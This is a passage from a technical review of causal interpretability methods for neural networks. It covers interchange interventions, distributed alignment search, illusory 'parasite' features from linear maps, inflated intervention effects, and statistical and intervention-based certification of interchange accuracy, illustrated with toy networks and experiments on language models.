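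The calculation needs a correction, because Makelov and colleagues swap along the whole line through the remaining part, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5 and nothing is lost, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote to their reply that rescaling would make the loss larger. But the diagonal direction also gives 5 under this test, because network G has a single output and removing the ignored part leaves the same line in both cases. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP writes 768 numbers into the running total.

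They are also right that using ignored directions is not in itself an error. But they also say that swaps stay among the natural states by construction, which is true only when the swap covers the whole layer. In network G, neither $(1, 0, 5)$ nor $(3, 2, 1)$ is natural. The two states differ in whether $h_2$ has moved, which matters only if single units are meaningful parts of the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that a rotation of the hidden layer makes the diagonal direction look like the genuine one. Network F is less open to this objection because no natural state crosses its third unit's threshold, whichever coordinates we use for the layer below.

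The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2, even though their measurements match. Wu and colleagues got an IIA of about 70% in the running total and 4% in the MLP. They regard 4% as a failure to find anything, and nobody relying on IIA would have reported a variable there. They point out that the other measure can fall by half without changing any answer, for instance when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a model often share a job, so three such shifts together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall. Each direction in that experiment was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it could have learned just to produce the source's answer.

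### Hidden pathways or parts that cancel?

Makelov and colleagues consider another reading of their result, that the MLP might contain two genuine representations whose effects cancel. For example, suppose two runs differ by $(1, 0)$ in some pair of coordinates, and the output equals the second coordinate. Swapping both coordinates has no effect. A swap along one diagonal adds $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ and raises the output by 0.5, and a swap along the other adds $(0.5,\ -0.5)$ and lowers it by 0.5. Describing this as one disconnected and one dormant direction predicts the same outputs as describing it as two active directions that cancel.

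Makelov and colleagues think that exact cancellation is unlikely to be widespread, which seems reasonable. When it does occur, a swap that breaks it can mislead. Grant and colleagues give the example of a layer with output $h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_3 + h_4)$, in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal. The base $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ gives 1 and the source $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ gives $-1$. Replacing only the base's $h_2$ with the source's also gives $-1$, although on natural states only $h_3$ and $h_4$ determine the output.

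In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared swapping a direction learned by DAS with swapping the whole activation vector at the same word and layer, in six language models with up to about a billion parameters. Swapping the learned direction had the larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, it changed the output although swapping the whole vector had no significant positive effect, even in combination with a second site in the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. All the sites were in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as the safer place to look.

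Much of the excess comes from the usual DAS training loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect and so favours directions whose effect the rest of the vector would normally counteract. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole vector instead, most of the excess disappeared. At the 4,300 sites, three quarters of the total effect ran through changes in attention, which suggests that the patches made later layers attend to words they otherwise would not have.

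These results support Makelov and colleagues on the main practical point, that a large effect after a learned swap is poor evidence that the network uses the site. They don't provide a test for illusions. Swapping the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as real also had a larger effect than swapping the whole running total, 140.7% against 123.6%. Even swapping a whole vector at one word leaves the vectors at the other words as they were in the base run, so the whole layer may still be in an unnatural state. In one model, swapping the vectors at two words had about 120% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

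### What natural states leave untested

A rule that every swap must end in a natural state would solve some of these problems. It would have blocked the map that fitted algorithm 3 to network A, because that map needed 999,000 separate vectors for its swapped states and network A has only a thousand natural ones. But the rule would also exclude a third of the swaps that correctly support algorithm 1 at $h_1$. Whole-layer swaps always satisfy the rule, but they only reproduce the source's answer. Every algorithm that solves the task predicts that answer, so these swaps can't distinguish between them.

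Some hypotheses differ only on states that no input produces. Algorithm 4, which describes the XOR network E, outputs 1 if "neither input is 1" and "both inputs are 1" are both false. Consider a variant that outputs 1 whenever these two variables have the same value. The two rules agree on all four inputs. They differ only when both variables are true, and no input makes both true. Swapping $h_2$ does so when the base is $(0, 0)$ and the source is $(1, 1)$. Network E then outputs 0, as algorithm 4 predicts, whereas the variant predicts 1.

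A researcher can choose between the two rules only by testing the network in a state that no input produces. In a trained network, the result would depend on how the weights happen to behave in a case that training never covered. The counterfactual latent loss doesn't help here, since there is no natural state to use as its target.

As with the capped output in the first section, the variant's failure matters only to someone who wants to predict the effects of edits. Researchers could therefore report IIA separately for swaps that produce states near natural ones and for swaps that don't. A high score near natural states still wouldn't prove that the network uses the variable, because the false features that Sutter and colleagues found with linear maps rely on directions that are active on ordinary inputs.

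## Experiments in which a linear map finds a feature the model does not use

In English, a verb agrees with its subject in number but not in gender, so "the man" and "the woman" both take "is". A language model that writes correct English does not need a variable that selects "is" for male subjects and "are" for female ones. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues nevertheless found such a variable using interchange interventions. Their alignment map only rotates the activations and stretches two coordinates, so it is far simpler than the unrestricted maps that can fit any algorithm.

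### How a map connects two unrelated directions

The map relies on two directions in activation space. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, such as the subject's gender, so that inputs with the property lie on one side of zero and those without it on the other, with a gap between them. A steering direction controls the output. Activations far enough along it one way produce one answer, and those far enough the other way produce the other. Sutter and colleagues use the term "parasite feature" when a map uses the discriminative direction to push activations along the steering direction, although the model itself doesn't connect the two.

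Their thought experiment takes a model that handles grammatical number correctly and adds a neuron that records the subject's gender. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. Network H is a small version of this. Its hidden layer is $(g, n)$, where $g$ is $-1$ for masculine and 1 for feminine subjects, and $n$ is $-0.5$ for singular and 0.5 for plural ones. The network outputs "are" if $n$ is above 0 and "is" otherwise.

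| State | $g$ | $n$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The women" | 1 | 0.5 | are |
| "The man", with $g$ from "the woman" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The man", with the diagonal part from "the woman" | 0 | 0.5 | are |
| "The woman", with the diagonal part from "the man" | 0 | −1.5 | is |

The diagonal is the direction $(1, 1)$. "The woman" differs from "the man" by $(2, 0)$, and the part of this difference along the diagonal is $(1, 1)$. Adding it to $(-1, -0.5)$ gives $(0, 0.5)$, and the network outputs "are". The swap in the opposite direction subtracts $(1, 1)$, and the verb stays "is". Gender now seems to control the verb, even though the network never uses $g$.

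A rotation can do this only if the two groups are far enough apart. If $g$ were $\pm 0.4$, the diagonal swap would raise $n$ by only 0.4, to $-0.1$, and the verb would still be "is". Other linear maps can amplify the difference. For a variable with a single coordinate, every swap under an invertible linear map has the form

$$h \leftarrow h_{\text{base}} + \langle r,\ h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}} \rangle\, w$$

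where $r$ is the direction from which the map reads the difference and $w$ is the direction in which it writes the change. A rotation forces $r$ and $w$ to be equal. A general linear map only needs their product $\langle r, w \rangle$ to be 1, so it can read gender and write as much number as it likes. In network H, with $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 0.5)$, the swap turns "the man" into $(-1, -0.5) + 2\,(1, 0.5) = (1, 0.5)$.

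This swap puts the network in the same state that "the women" produces, so a researcher who checked only whether the state was natural would find nothing wrong. Some false features rely on dormant directions, which hardly vary on ordinary inputs. The false features here are different, because the steering direction in network H is active whenever the model reads a plural subject.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the model has both directions and the groups are well enough separated. The shift between groups must move every activation past the steering threshold, and the differences within a group must be too small to change the answer. A second theorem covers rotations, under stricter conditions.

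The theorems also require the network to agree with the algorithm when base and source are the same input, an assumption the paper doesn't list. Network H doesn't meet this requirement, because it outputs "is" for "the woman" and the false rule requires "are". The false rule has an IIA of 75% over the four base-source pairs of "the man" and "the woman". A false rule can reach 100% only on a task where it gives the same answers as the model.

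### The gender rule in trained models

The first experiment used Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, and sentences whose subjects were all singular. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences to make a feminine subject produce a plural verb, and tested them on 50 new pairs. They also trained the maps to leave the output unchanged when the two subjects in a pair had the same gender, which avoids the conflict with the model's own answers.

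Their map rotates the activations at the subject's last token, stretches two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of those two. For comparison, they trained ordinary DAS, which rotates the activations and swaps one coordinate without stretching. Several verbs can follow each sentence, so instead of IIA they reported how much a swap multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form. With the stretch, swaps based on the gender rule had a strong effect across Pythia's layers. Rotation alone had a weaker effect.

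The stretched map does not outperform the rotation in every model. At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, it multiplied the odds by about 17 and the rotation by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, the stretched map multiplied them by 12 and the rotation by 13. Ordinary DAS, which uses the rotation, was just as good at finding the gender rule there, so a ban on stretching would not have helped. Sutter and colleagues don't know whether this is a peculiarity of the model or the problem grows with scale.

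A false feature of this kind would mislead no one, because nobody would seriously propose that gender determines whether an English verb is singular or plural. The second experiment is more worrying because other researchers had already proposed its variable.

### The carried 1 in two-digit addition

To add 27 and 64 on paper, you add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, tests whether language models have a variable for this carry. Suppose the base is $27 + 64 = 91$, which needs a carry, and the source is $18 + 11 = 29$, which doesn't. Replacing only the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

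Ordinary DAS did badly on this variable. At its best layer, it reached an IIA of 65% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 35% in Gemma 2, which was no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, DAS reached 91% in Llama for a variable that stores the position of the right option. *MIB* suggests that the models may have no carry variable, or that they may store it non-linearly, in which case more complex maps might find it.

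Sutter and colleagues also tried a slightly more complex map on the same Llama model, combining the rotation with a stretch of two coordinates. They trained it on 34,400 pairs at the last token of the prompt and tested it on 1,000 new ones. At layer 20, the IIA was at least 96.6%. From this result alone, a researcher would probably conclude that Llama carries the 1 and that earlier maps were too rigid to show it.

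Three further tests count against this reading, and the most convincing one uses deliberately false hypotheses. The researchers kept the same inputs and the same layer but trained the map to change the answer by a number other than 10. With a step of 3, removing the carry from $27 + 64$ should give 88. No sensible method of addition works like this, yet the IIA was at least 96.6% for every step from 1 to 9. The model separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and it has directions that shift its answer up or down. The map can apparently connect that separation to any of these directions, so its success with a step of 10 is very little evidence about how Llama adds.

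They also picked a random prompt for each point in the plane of the two stretched coordinates, moved the prompt's activations to that point and recorded the change in the answer. For genuine number agreement in Pythia, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones. In the addition task, the original prompts all lay in a region where the answer did not change. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, while moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10.

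The position of the prompts is more informative here than the right angle between the diagonals, because stretching a plane changes its angles. The regions also look wrong for a carry, because moving a sum to the "carry" side should add 10 only if the sum had no carry before, but the map of the plane shows a region that adds 10 to prompts chosen at random.

The third test removed both coordinates from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes instead gave an average accuracy of 99.12%. Nearly half of all pairs of final digits produce a carry, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should have made far more mistakes. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components could have compensated for the removal, as happens in the experiments on backup behaviour.

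The tests show that the IIA would have been high whether or not Llama had a carry variable. They don't prove that it has none, since it might store one non-linearly. They also don't strictly prove that the map for a step of 10 is false. The argument that the two directions concern unrelated concepts works for gender and verb number, but a carry does add 10 to a sum. Sutter and colleagues also don't formally define "causally independent".

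This is a problem for benchmarks that reward high IIA. On the carry task, stretching two coordinates is enough to beat the baselines in *MIB*, although *MIB* says that beating them would require genuine progress. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark and lists one method that adds a non-linear network to DAS. Such methods may well find variables that rotations miss, but they also have more freedom to connect unrelated directions. A leaderboard that ranks by IIA can't show which of these produced a high score.

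### Why part of an activation can do more than the whole

In network H, replacing the entire hidden layer for "the man" with the one for "the woman" does not change the verb, because both phrases take "is". Replacing only the diagonal part does change the verb. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz derive when part of a swap has a larger effect than the whole swap, and how much larger it can be.

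Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations at some site, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output score, which gives the score's sensitivity to each activation. For small changes, swapping the whole vector and swapping only its part along a direction $d$ of length 1 change the score by

$$\text{whole: } \langle w, \Delta \rangle \qquad\qquad \text{part: } \langle w, d \rangle \langle d, \Delta \rangle$$

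If we split the activations into perpendicular directions, the effects of swapping each part add up to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the other parts change the output in the opposite direction. In network H, the score is $n$, so $w = (0, 1)$, and $\Delta = (2, 0)$. Swapping along one diagonal raises the score by 1, swapping along the other lowers it by 1, and swapping the whole activation leaves it unchanged.

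The same thing happens in less extreme cases. Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so that the whole swap changes the score by 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes it by 1.207, and the perpendicular direction by $-0.207$. The halfway direction does better because it also moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although base and source don't differ there at all. If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$, the largest effect that a single direction can have is

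$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times the effect of the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle at the readout, the last activation vector before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7 degrees, which allows a single direction to have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole vector.

The usual DAS loss, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at the readout on up to 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Swapping the whole readout vector gives exactly the source's output, so they knew the correct size of the effect in advance. With cross-entropy, the median effect of the learned direction in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the correct size. When they started from the same directions but penalised the distance from the correct effect, the learned direction's effect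 was typically within 3% of it.

So the loss accounts for most of the difference, but an effect can be inflated without training. Earlier in the network, the direction of the average difference between the two groups of activations had 0.88 times the effect of swapping whole vectors, and the direction of the average gradient had 0.93 times. The untrained direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect.

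In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B has to call a film great or terrible after the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Replacing the whole activation vector at "cherished" in layer 10 with one from a negative review had about 9% of the effect of replacing the entire review. Replacing only the component along the DAS direction at the same place had 86%. When the researchers held the model's attention at its original values, the effect of the DAS replacement also fell to 9%, so nearly all of its additional effect depended on changes in attention.

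Inflation also affects published comparisons of methods. CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora and colleagues with 29 grammar tasks, scores methods by how far they shift the odds between two answers. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculated that DAS scores 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as swapping the whole vector, depending on model size. No other method in the benchmark consistently beat the whole-vector swap. DAS may find better directions than the other methods, but it is also the only one trained to produce a larger effect, so its higher score is weak evidence that it locates variables better.

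IIA misses some of this because it only measures whether the answer changed. At the readout, DAS had an inflated effect in 1,103 combinations of task and model, but its IIA was significantly higher than the whole-vector swap's in only 555 of them. In another 317, both methods scored 100%, so IIA couldn't show the difference.

### Comparing with the whole vector

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that researchers report every learned effect alongside the effect of swapping the whole vector at the same site. The whole-vector swap takes a few runs per pair and no training. If the learned effect is larger, the excess is not additional evidence that the site matters. If the whole-vector swap has no measurable effect, even when combined with a swap of a second region in the same layer, a learned effect at that site is not evidence that the network uses it.

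The comparison would expose the gender rule immediately, since swapping the whole vector between "the man" and "the woman" shouldn't make "are" more likely. It is much less useful for the carry. Under the algorithm, the answer to $27 + 64$ should become 81 after the swap, but a whole-vector swap late in the network pushes it towards the source's answer, 29, so the two numbers being compared measure different things. Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks all avoid this problem because the predicted answer after a swap is always the source's own answer.

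Swapping a correct variable alone can also change the output more than swapping the whole layer. Network A from the first section adds $h_1 = a + b$ to $h_2 = c$. With $(1, 2, 3)$ as the base and $(9, 9, 0)$ as the source, swapping the whole layer raises the output from 6 to 18. Swapping only $h_1$ raises it to 21, because $h_2$ stays at 3 instead of dropping to 0. This happens even though the network uses $h_1$ and $h_1$ was not found by training. Comparing the two effects is therefore safest on pairs of inputs that differ only in the property under study. On six agreement tasks, Tanyel and Ayvaz checked whether other differences between the inputs explained the excess. They built new pairs that differed only in the subject's number, and the effects were just as inflated.

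Training DAS to match the whole-vector effect avoids most of the inflation, but the size of the learned effect then stops being a finding.

### False hypotheses and new inputs as controls

Testing a map on deliberately false hypotheses works where the whole-vector comparison doesn't, and it settled the question for the carry. The prediction doesn't have to equal the source's answer, and the test uses the same combination of map, layer and data that produced the high score. If the map fits the false hypotheses as well as the proposed one, its IIA is no reason to believe the proposed one.

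A step of 3 is a good control because it uses the same property and requires the same kind of change. If the map failed on a false hypothesis for an unrelated reason, such as an output the model can hardly produce, the proposed variable would look better than it is. Failure on the controls also doesn't prove the proposed variable right. The computing time is moderate for a model of this size. Training one carry map at one layer took 95 minutes on a single graphics processor, so nine false steps take about 14 hours.

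Arora and colleagues had already included a control of this kind in CausalGym, with arbitrary labels in place of the real ones. Tanyel and Ayvaz reanalysed the published results by subtracting the scores for arbitrary labels from those for real labels. On the median task, DAS then beat the whole-vector swap only in the two smallest of nine model sizes. But this control applies to a task as a whole, so it doesn't show which layers and words have inflated effects.

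A map that works on new words may still have found a feature the model does not use. Sutter and colleagues trained a map in Llama to make the topic of a review control its sentiment, with food counting as negative and entertainment as positive. The test reviews used nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training. Swaps such as "breakfast" for "concert" still multiplied the odds of the predicted sentiment by about 37. Testing on new words doesn't prevent this when the model separates food from entertainment in the same way for all of them.

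In this experiment, swaps between two nouns of the same kind also changed the odds, by a factor of about 4. This looks suspicious, because such a swap should not change a variable that holds only the topic, and so should not change the output. Averaging over all pairs could hide this effect, so it seems worth reporting these swaps separately.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found a similar pattern for inflated effects. On held-out prompts about cities, DAS exceeded the whole-vector effect in 223 of the 224 cases where a single direction could exceed it. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences used a different grammatical construction or template. New constructions are therefore the better test, although a correct variable might also fail it if the model stores that variable differently in different constructions.

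### What a high IIA under a linear map still supports

A high IIA on new inputs shows that a linear map can read a difference between the inputs from the layer, and that moving the activations in a certain direction produces the predicted answers. For example, the diagonal swap in network H does produce "are". This may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network's output. But a high IIA doesn't show whether the network uses that difference to produce its answers when nobody intervenes.

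Outside evidence can make that more plausible. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that causally tested variables were better than features chosen without regard to their causal role at predicting whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. So at least some variables that researchers find with interventions are informative about ordinary behaviour, which would be surprising if they were all false.

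A researcher can apply the same idea to a single variable by reading its value in unmodified runs and checking whether it predicts the output. The gender rule fails this check because the model writes "is" after singular subjects of either gender. The carry map would probably pass, because its coordinates separate sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and Llama nearly always gets the sum right. The coordinates would therefore predict Llama's answers whether or not the model uses them to add.

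## What a finite set of inputs can certify

Interchange interventions can fail to separate two algorithms just because the available inputs follow a pattern, even when the site is right and no flexible map is used. Suppose every available input in the addition task satisfies $c = a + 2$, as $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(4, 5, 6)$ do. Eighty of the thousand possible inputs fit this rule.

Algorithm 1, which stores $S = a + b$, and algorithm 2, which stores $T = b + c$, make the same prediction whenever the first and third digits change by the same amount between base and source. This is always true on these inputs because $c = a + 2$. With $(a, b, c)$ as the base and $(a', b', c')$ as the source, swapping $S$ gives $a' + b' + c$ and swapping $T$ gives $a + b' + c'$, and both equal $a + a' + b' + 2$. The algorithms agree on all 6,400 pairs, so running more swaps on these inputs can't distinguish them.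 In network A, which adds $h_1 = a + b$ to $h_2 = c$, both algorithms have an IIA of 100% at $h_1$ on these pairs, although algorithm 2 scored only 6.7% at $h_1$ over all million pairs.

On these eighty inputs, $T$ is always $S + 2$, so the two variables are two names for one quantity. Recording every activation wouldn't separate them either. Consider network J:

$$h_1 = b + c - 2, \qquad h_2 = a + 2, \qquad h_3 = b + c, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

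Network J adds correctly on all thousand inputs, using algorithm 2. But on the eighty inputs, each of its hidden units has the same value as in network A. The output formula is also the same, so any change to the hidden layer, even to arbitrary values, has the same result in both networks. The two networks give different results when $h_1$ from the source $(4, 5, 7)$, which is not one of the eighty, is swapped into a run on $(1, 2, 3)$. Network A then outputs 12 and network J outputs 13.

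With a network this small, anyone can type in $(4, 5, 7)$ or look at the weights. In a language model, the weights are unreadable, and a researcher who doesn't suspect the pattern has no reason to try the input that breaks it. Some definitions of abstraction apply only to a fixed set of inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines causal abstraction as agreement on every pair in a given dataset, and Sutter and colleagues call the relation that DAS tests an "input-restricted" abstraction. By such a definition, algorithm 2 is an abstraction of network A on the eighty inputs.

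A finite test can have three separate problems. It may leave out some inputs, researchers may run too few of the pairs that the included inputs allow, and the average result may be good even though the algorithm always fails on one group of inputs.

### Too few pairs

An IIA measured on a sample is an estimate of the IIA over some larger population of pairs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, works out how far off it can be. The researcher first has to state the population, meaning how the inputs are drawn and how the swaps are chosen. If $n$ randomly drawn swaps give an estimate $\hat\theta$, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true value $\theta$ satisfies

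$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), a test on 1,000 pairs, like the one for the carry map in Llama, has a margin of 4.3 percentage points. A margin of 5 points requires 738 pairs, and a margin of 1 point requires 18,445.

This guarantee assumes that the researcher fixed $n$ in advance. People often look at the result after a few hundred swaps and stop if it is good, which makes an overestimate more likely. Asiaee instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct with probability $1 - \delta$. The simplest version allows an error probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ for the check after $n$ swaps. These probabilities sum to $\delta$ over all $n$, so a researcher can check after every swap and stop at any time. However, the margin after 1,000 swaps grows from 4.3 to 9.5 points.

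A second method needs far fewer swaps when nearly all of them succeed. Suppose a gambler bets against the claim that the IIA is only 90%. Each success multiplies the stake by 1.05, and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, because $0.9 \times 1.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 1$. The chance that a fair game ever turns 1 coin into 20 is at most 1 in 20. Sixty-two successes in a row would multiply the stake by more than 20, so after such a run we can reject the claim with 95% confidence. The method adjusts the size of the bets as results come in, and it too remains valid however often the researcher checks.

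Asiaee tested both methods on an image classifier with 512 units in its second hidden layer. The candidate explanations were smaller networks made by merging those units into fewer units. In each trial, every retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped.

| Units kept | Estimated IIA | Swaps needed to certify 90%, Hoeffding | Swaps needed to certify 90%, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 92.9% | more than 10,000 | 1,813 |
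| 128 | 95.6% | 3,393 | 131 |
| 256 | 98.4% | 1,219 | 93 |

To certify at least 95%, the largest of these needs only 342 swaps with betting, compared with 9,849 with Hoeffding's bound. Betting's tighter intervals also help with comparisons. When Asiaee compared merging with random pruning, the estimated difference was 3.3 points, with a margin of 1.6 points under betting and 6.7 under the other method, so only the betting interval excluded zero.

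IIA depends heavily on which swaps are tested. The network with 256 units had an IIA of 98.4% when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Neither figure is more correct, and a paper that reports only one of them without the swap probability leaves out information readers need to interpret it.

Researchers who search many sites and report the best one need a further correction. The simplest is to divide $\delta$ by the number of sites. For 100 sites and a margin of 5 points, this raises the number of pairs per site from 738 to 1,659. Few papers make this correction, although the increase is modest. Researchers may also want to look for failures, but a plain average over the cases they pick would be biased. Asiaee's solution is to draw some swaps from the stated population and others from wherever failures seem likely, then give less weight to the kinds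 of swap that this over-represents. In one test, this method needed 131 swaps instead of 64 to certify a good abstraction, so it seems better suited to finding counterexamples.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) goes beyond sampling and proves that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's on every input in a continuous region. The method runs the circuit and the network on the same input and uses a verification program to check whether any input in the region makes their outputs differ by more than the tolerance. Circuits that had passed a test on sampled images stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits found with the verifier did so every time and were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second.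 The networks were small image classifiers, and the regions were small neighbourhoods around known images, so the proofs don't cover images of a different kind.

This method cannot distinguish the two algorithms on the eighty inputs. Sixty-two successful swaps would certify algorithm 2 at $h_1$, just as they would algorithm 1, and the certificate would be true because the IIA on that population is 100%. Asiaee acknowledges this limit, describing the method as a solution to an estimation problem that leaves open whether the abstraction captures the causal structure of interest.

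### Pairs that never occur

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a lower limit on the errors of anyone who learns only from such restricted data. Let $R(P, P')$ be the share of the allowed interventions on which candidates $P$ and $P'$ predict different results. Let $\hat{P}$ be the candidate that the learner picks and $P^\star$ the truth. Then

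$$\max_{P^\star}\ \mathbb{E}\,R(\hat{P}, P^\star) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{P, P'} R(P, P')$$

where all the maxima run over candidates that fit the data perfectly. The proof takes two lines. The learner sees the same data whether $P$ or $P'$ is true, and so makes the same choice in both cases. Whatever that choice is, it must disagree with $P$ or with $P'$ on at least half of the interventions that separate them.

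The same argument works for the addition task. Algorithms 1 and 2 give different predictions for 93.3% of the million swaps. Someone who has seen only the eighty inputs must therefore expect to be wrong about nearly 47% of swaps in at least one of networks A and J. The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so more data of the same kind can't lower this minimum expected error.

Interventions outside the pattern can separate these candidates, and Khanzadeh and colleagues give a procedure for choosing them, called Interventional Separation Selection (ISS). It starts with every candidate that fits the observations, then looks for an intervention for which at least two of them predict different results. By default, it picks the one that departs least from what was observed. The researcher runs this intervention on the real system and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong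 result. These steps repeat until no allowed intervention within a chosen distance of the observations, called the radius, separates any two remaining candidates.

If the truth was among the candidates at the start, no result can eliminate it. So when the loop ends, every survivor agrees with the truth on every allowed intervention within the radius, including those nobody ran. The researcher can check this certificate by comparing the survivors only with each other, without knowing which of them is right.

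Algorithms 1, 2 and 3 are the candidates for what $h_1$ holds in network A, where algorithm 3 stores the larger of the first two digits. With $(1, 2, 3)$ as the base and $(4, 5, 7)$ as the source, the output after the swap should be 12 under algorithm 1, 13 under algorithm 2 and 9 under algorithm 3. Network A outputs 12, which rules out algorithms 2 and 3. If one of the three candidates is correct, it must be algorithm 1, so this one swap determines the results of the other 999,999.

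Finding the next intervention can be hard. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether any intervention below a given cost separates two candidates is NP-complete, even when all variables are true or false and each depends on at most two others. A proposed intervention is easy to check, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case. The problem is this hard because a causal model can contain any logical formula. If one candidate computes the formula and the other always outputs "false", then separating them means finding inputs that make the formula true, which is satisfiability, the first problem proved NP-complete. If each intervention may change only a few variables, the problem is no longer hard, because a computer can try every intervention.

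The main experiment by Khanzadeh and colleagues uses images of three handwritten digits. Digits of 5 or more count as large. The first digit, the pointer, selects the left of the other two if it is small and the right if it is large. The label is 1 if the selected digit is large. In the observed images, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so a network can get every label right from colour alone. Ordinary image networks did this. After training on up to 60,000 such images, the networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit, for example by changing its colour, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases. If one digit in ten had a random colour during training, this error fell to 3%.

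They then used ISS to audit networks with a more convenient design, in which a separate part processes each digit and ends in a single unit. The site of each variable was therefore known, but not how the unit depends on shape and colour. A log of 3,000 observed images provides little evidence of how the unit responds to colours that a digit of a given size never has.

ISS needed an average of 13.6 image edits per image, out of roughly 210 allowed edits, to certify a network's behaviour within the chosen radius. Random probing with the same stopping rule needed about eight times as many. Khanzadeh and colleagues checked the certificates by running every allowed edit. For the 96% of images where the true description was among the candidates, all 1,728 runs ended in a certificate that was correct to within 0.05 in the output probability. For the remaining images, 12% of the certificates were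 wrong.

### Certificates when the true model is missing

The assumption that the true algorithm is among the candidates is called realizability, and nothing in the loop tests it. For example, the hidden layer of network C just copies the digits. With the same three candidates for $h_1$, the same swap now gives 9, which rules out algorithms 1 and 2 and leaves algorithm 3, which happens to predict 9. Since only one candidate is left, the loop stops and certifies that $h_1$ holds the larger of the first two digits. But $h_1$ actually holds the first digit, and algorithm 3 gives the wrong prediction for 67% of all swaps at that unit.

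Khanzadeh and colleagues deliberately produced the same failure in three image networks. Each has a unit that seems to represent the pointer and agrees with it on every observed image, but a second pathway makes the selection. Setting the unit to another value has no effect, although it should have one under every candidate. When the researchers edited only images, the certificates were correct, because the candidates still described the networks' outward behaviour. When they also allowed direct changes to the pointer unit, 97% of the runs at the larger of two radii ended in a false certificate.

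ISS is efficient because it runs only interventions on which candidates disagree. All the candidates agreed about the pointer unit, so ISS did not test it. Twenty random interventions run after certification refuted 69% of the false certificates. Random probing, which does not use the candidates' predictions, found a contradiction in 97% of runs but required more interventions.

A certificate that is wrong on 5% of the allowed interventions passes twenty random checks 36% of the time. Catching an error rate $\rho$ with probability $1 - \beta$ takes about $\ln(1/\beta)/\rho$ checks, which is 60 for a 5% error rate and 95% probability. If twenty checks find no contradiction, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the certificate is wrong on less than 14% of interventions. This is a statistical guarantee like Asiaee's, rather than a guarantee about every intervention.

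Realizability requires the list of candidates to contain the right algorithm together with the right site and map, which is a much stronger assumption for a language model than for these networks. Khanzadeh and colleagues note that representations spread over many units would first need a learned alignment. Finding the candidates is a separate problem. For now, it is sensible to use ISS to choose among the explanations people have thought of, and to set aside a fixed number of random swaps to check whether all of them are wrong.

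### Averages that hide regions of failure

An IIA of 78% could mean that an algorithm fails occasionally on all kinds of input, or that it works perfectly on some inputs and not on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate these cases with a graph in which every input is a point. A line connects two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If every point in a set is connected to every other, the algorithm passes every test on those inputs. Finding the largest such set is too hard in general, so they use a greedy search and accept sets with at least 98% of the possible lines.

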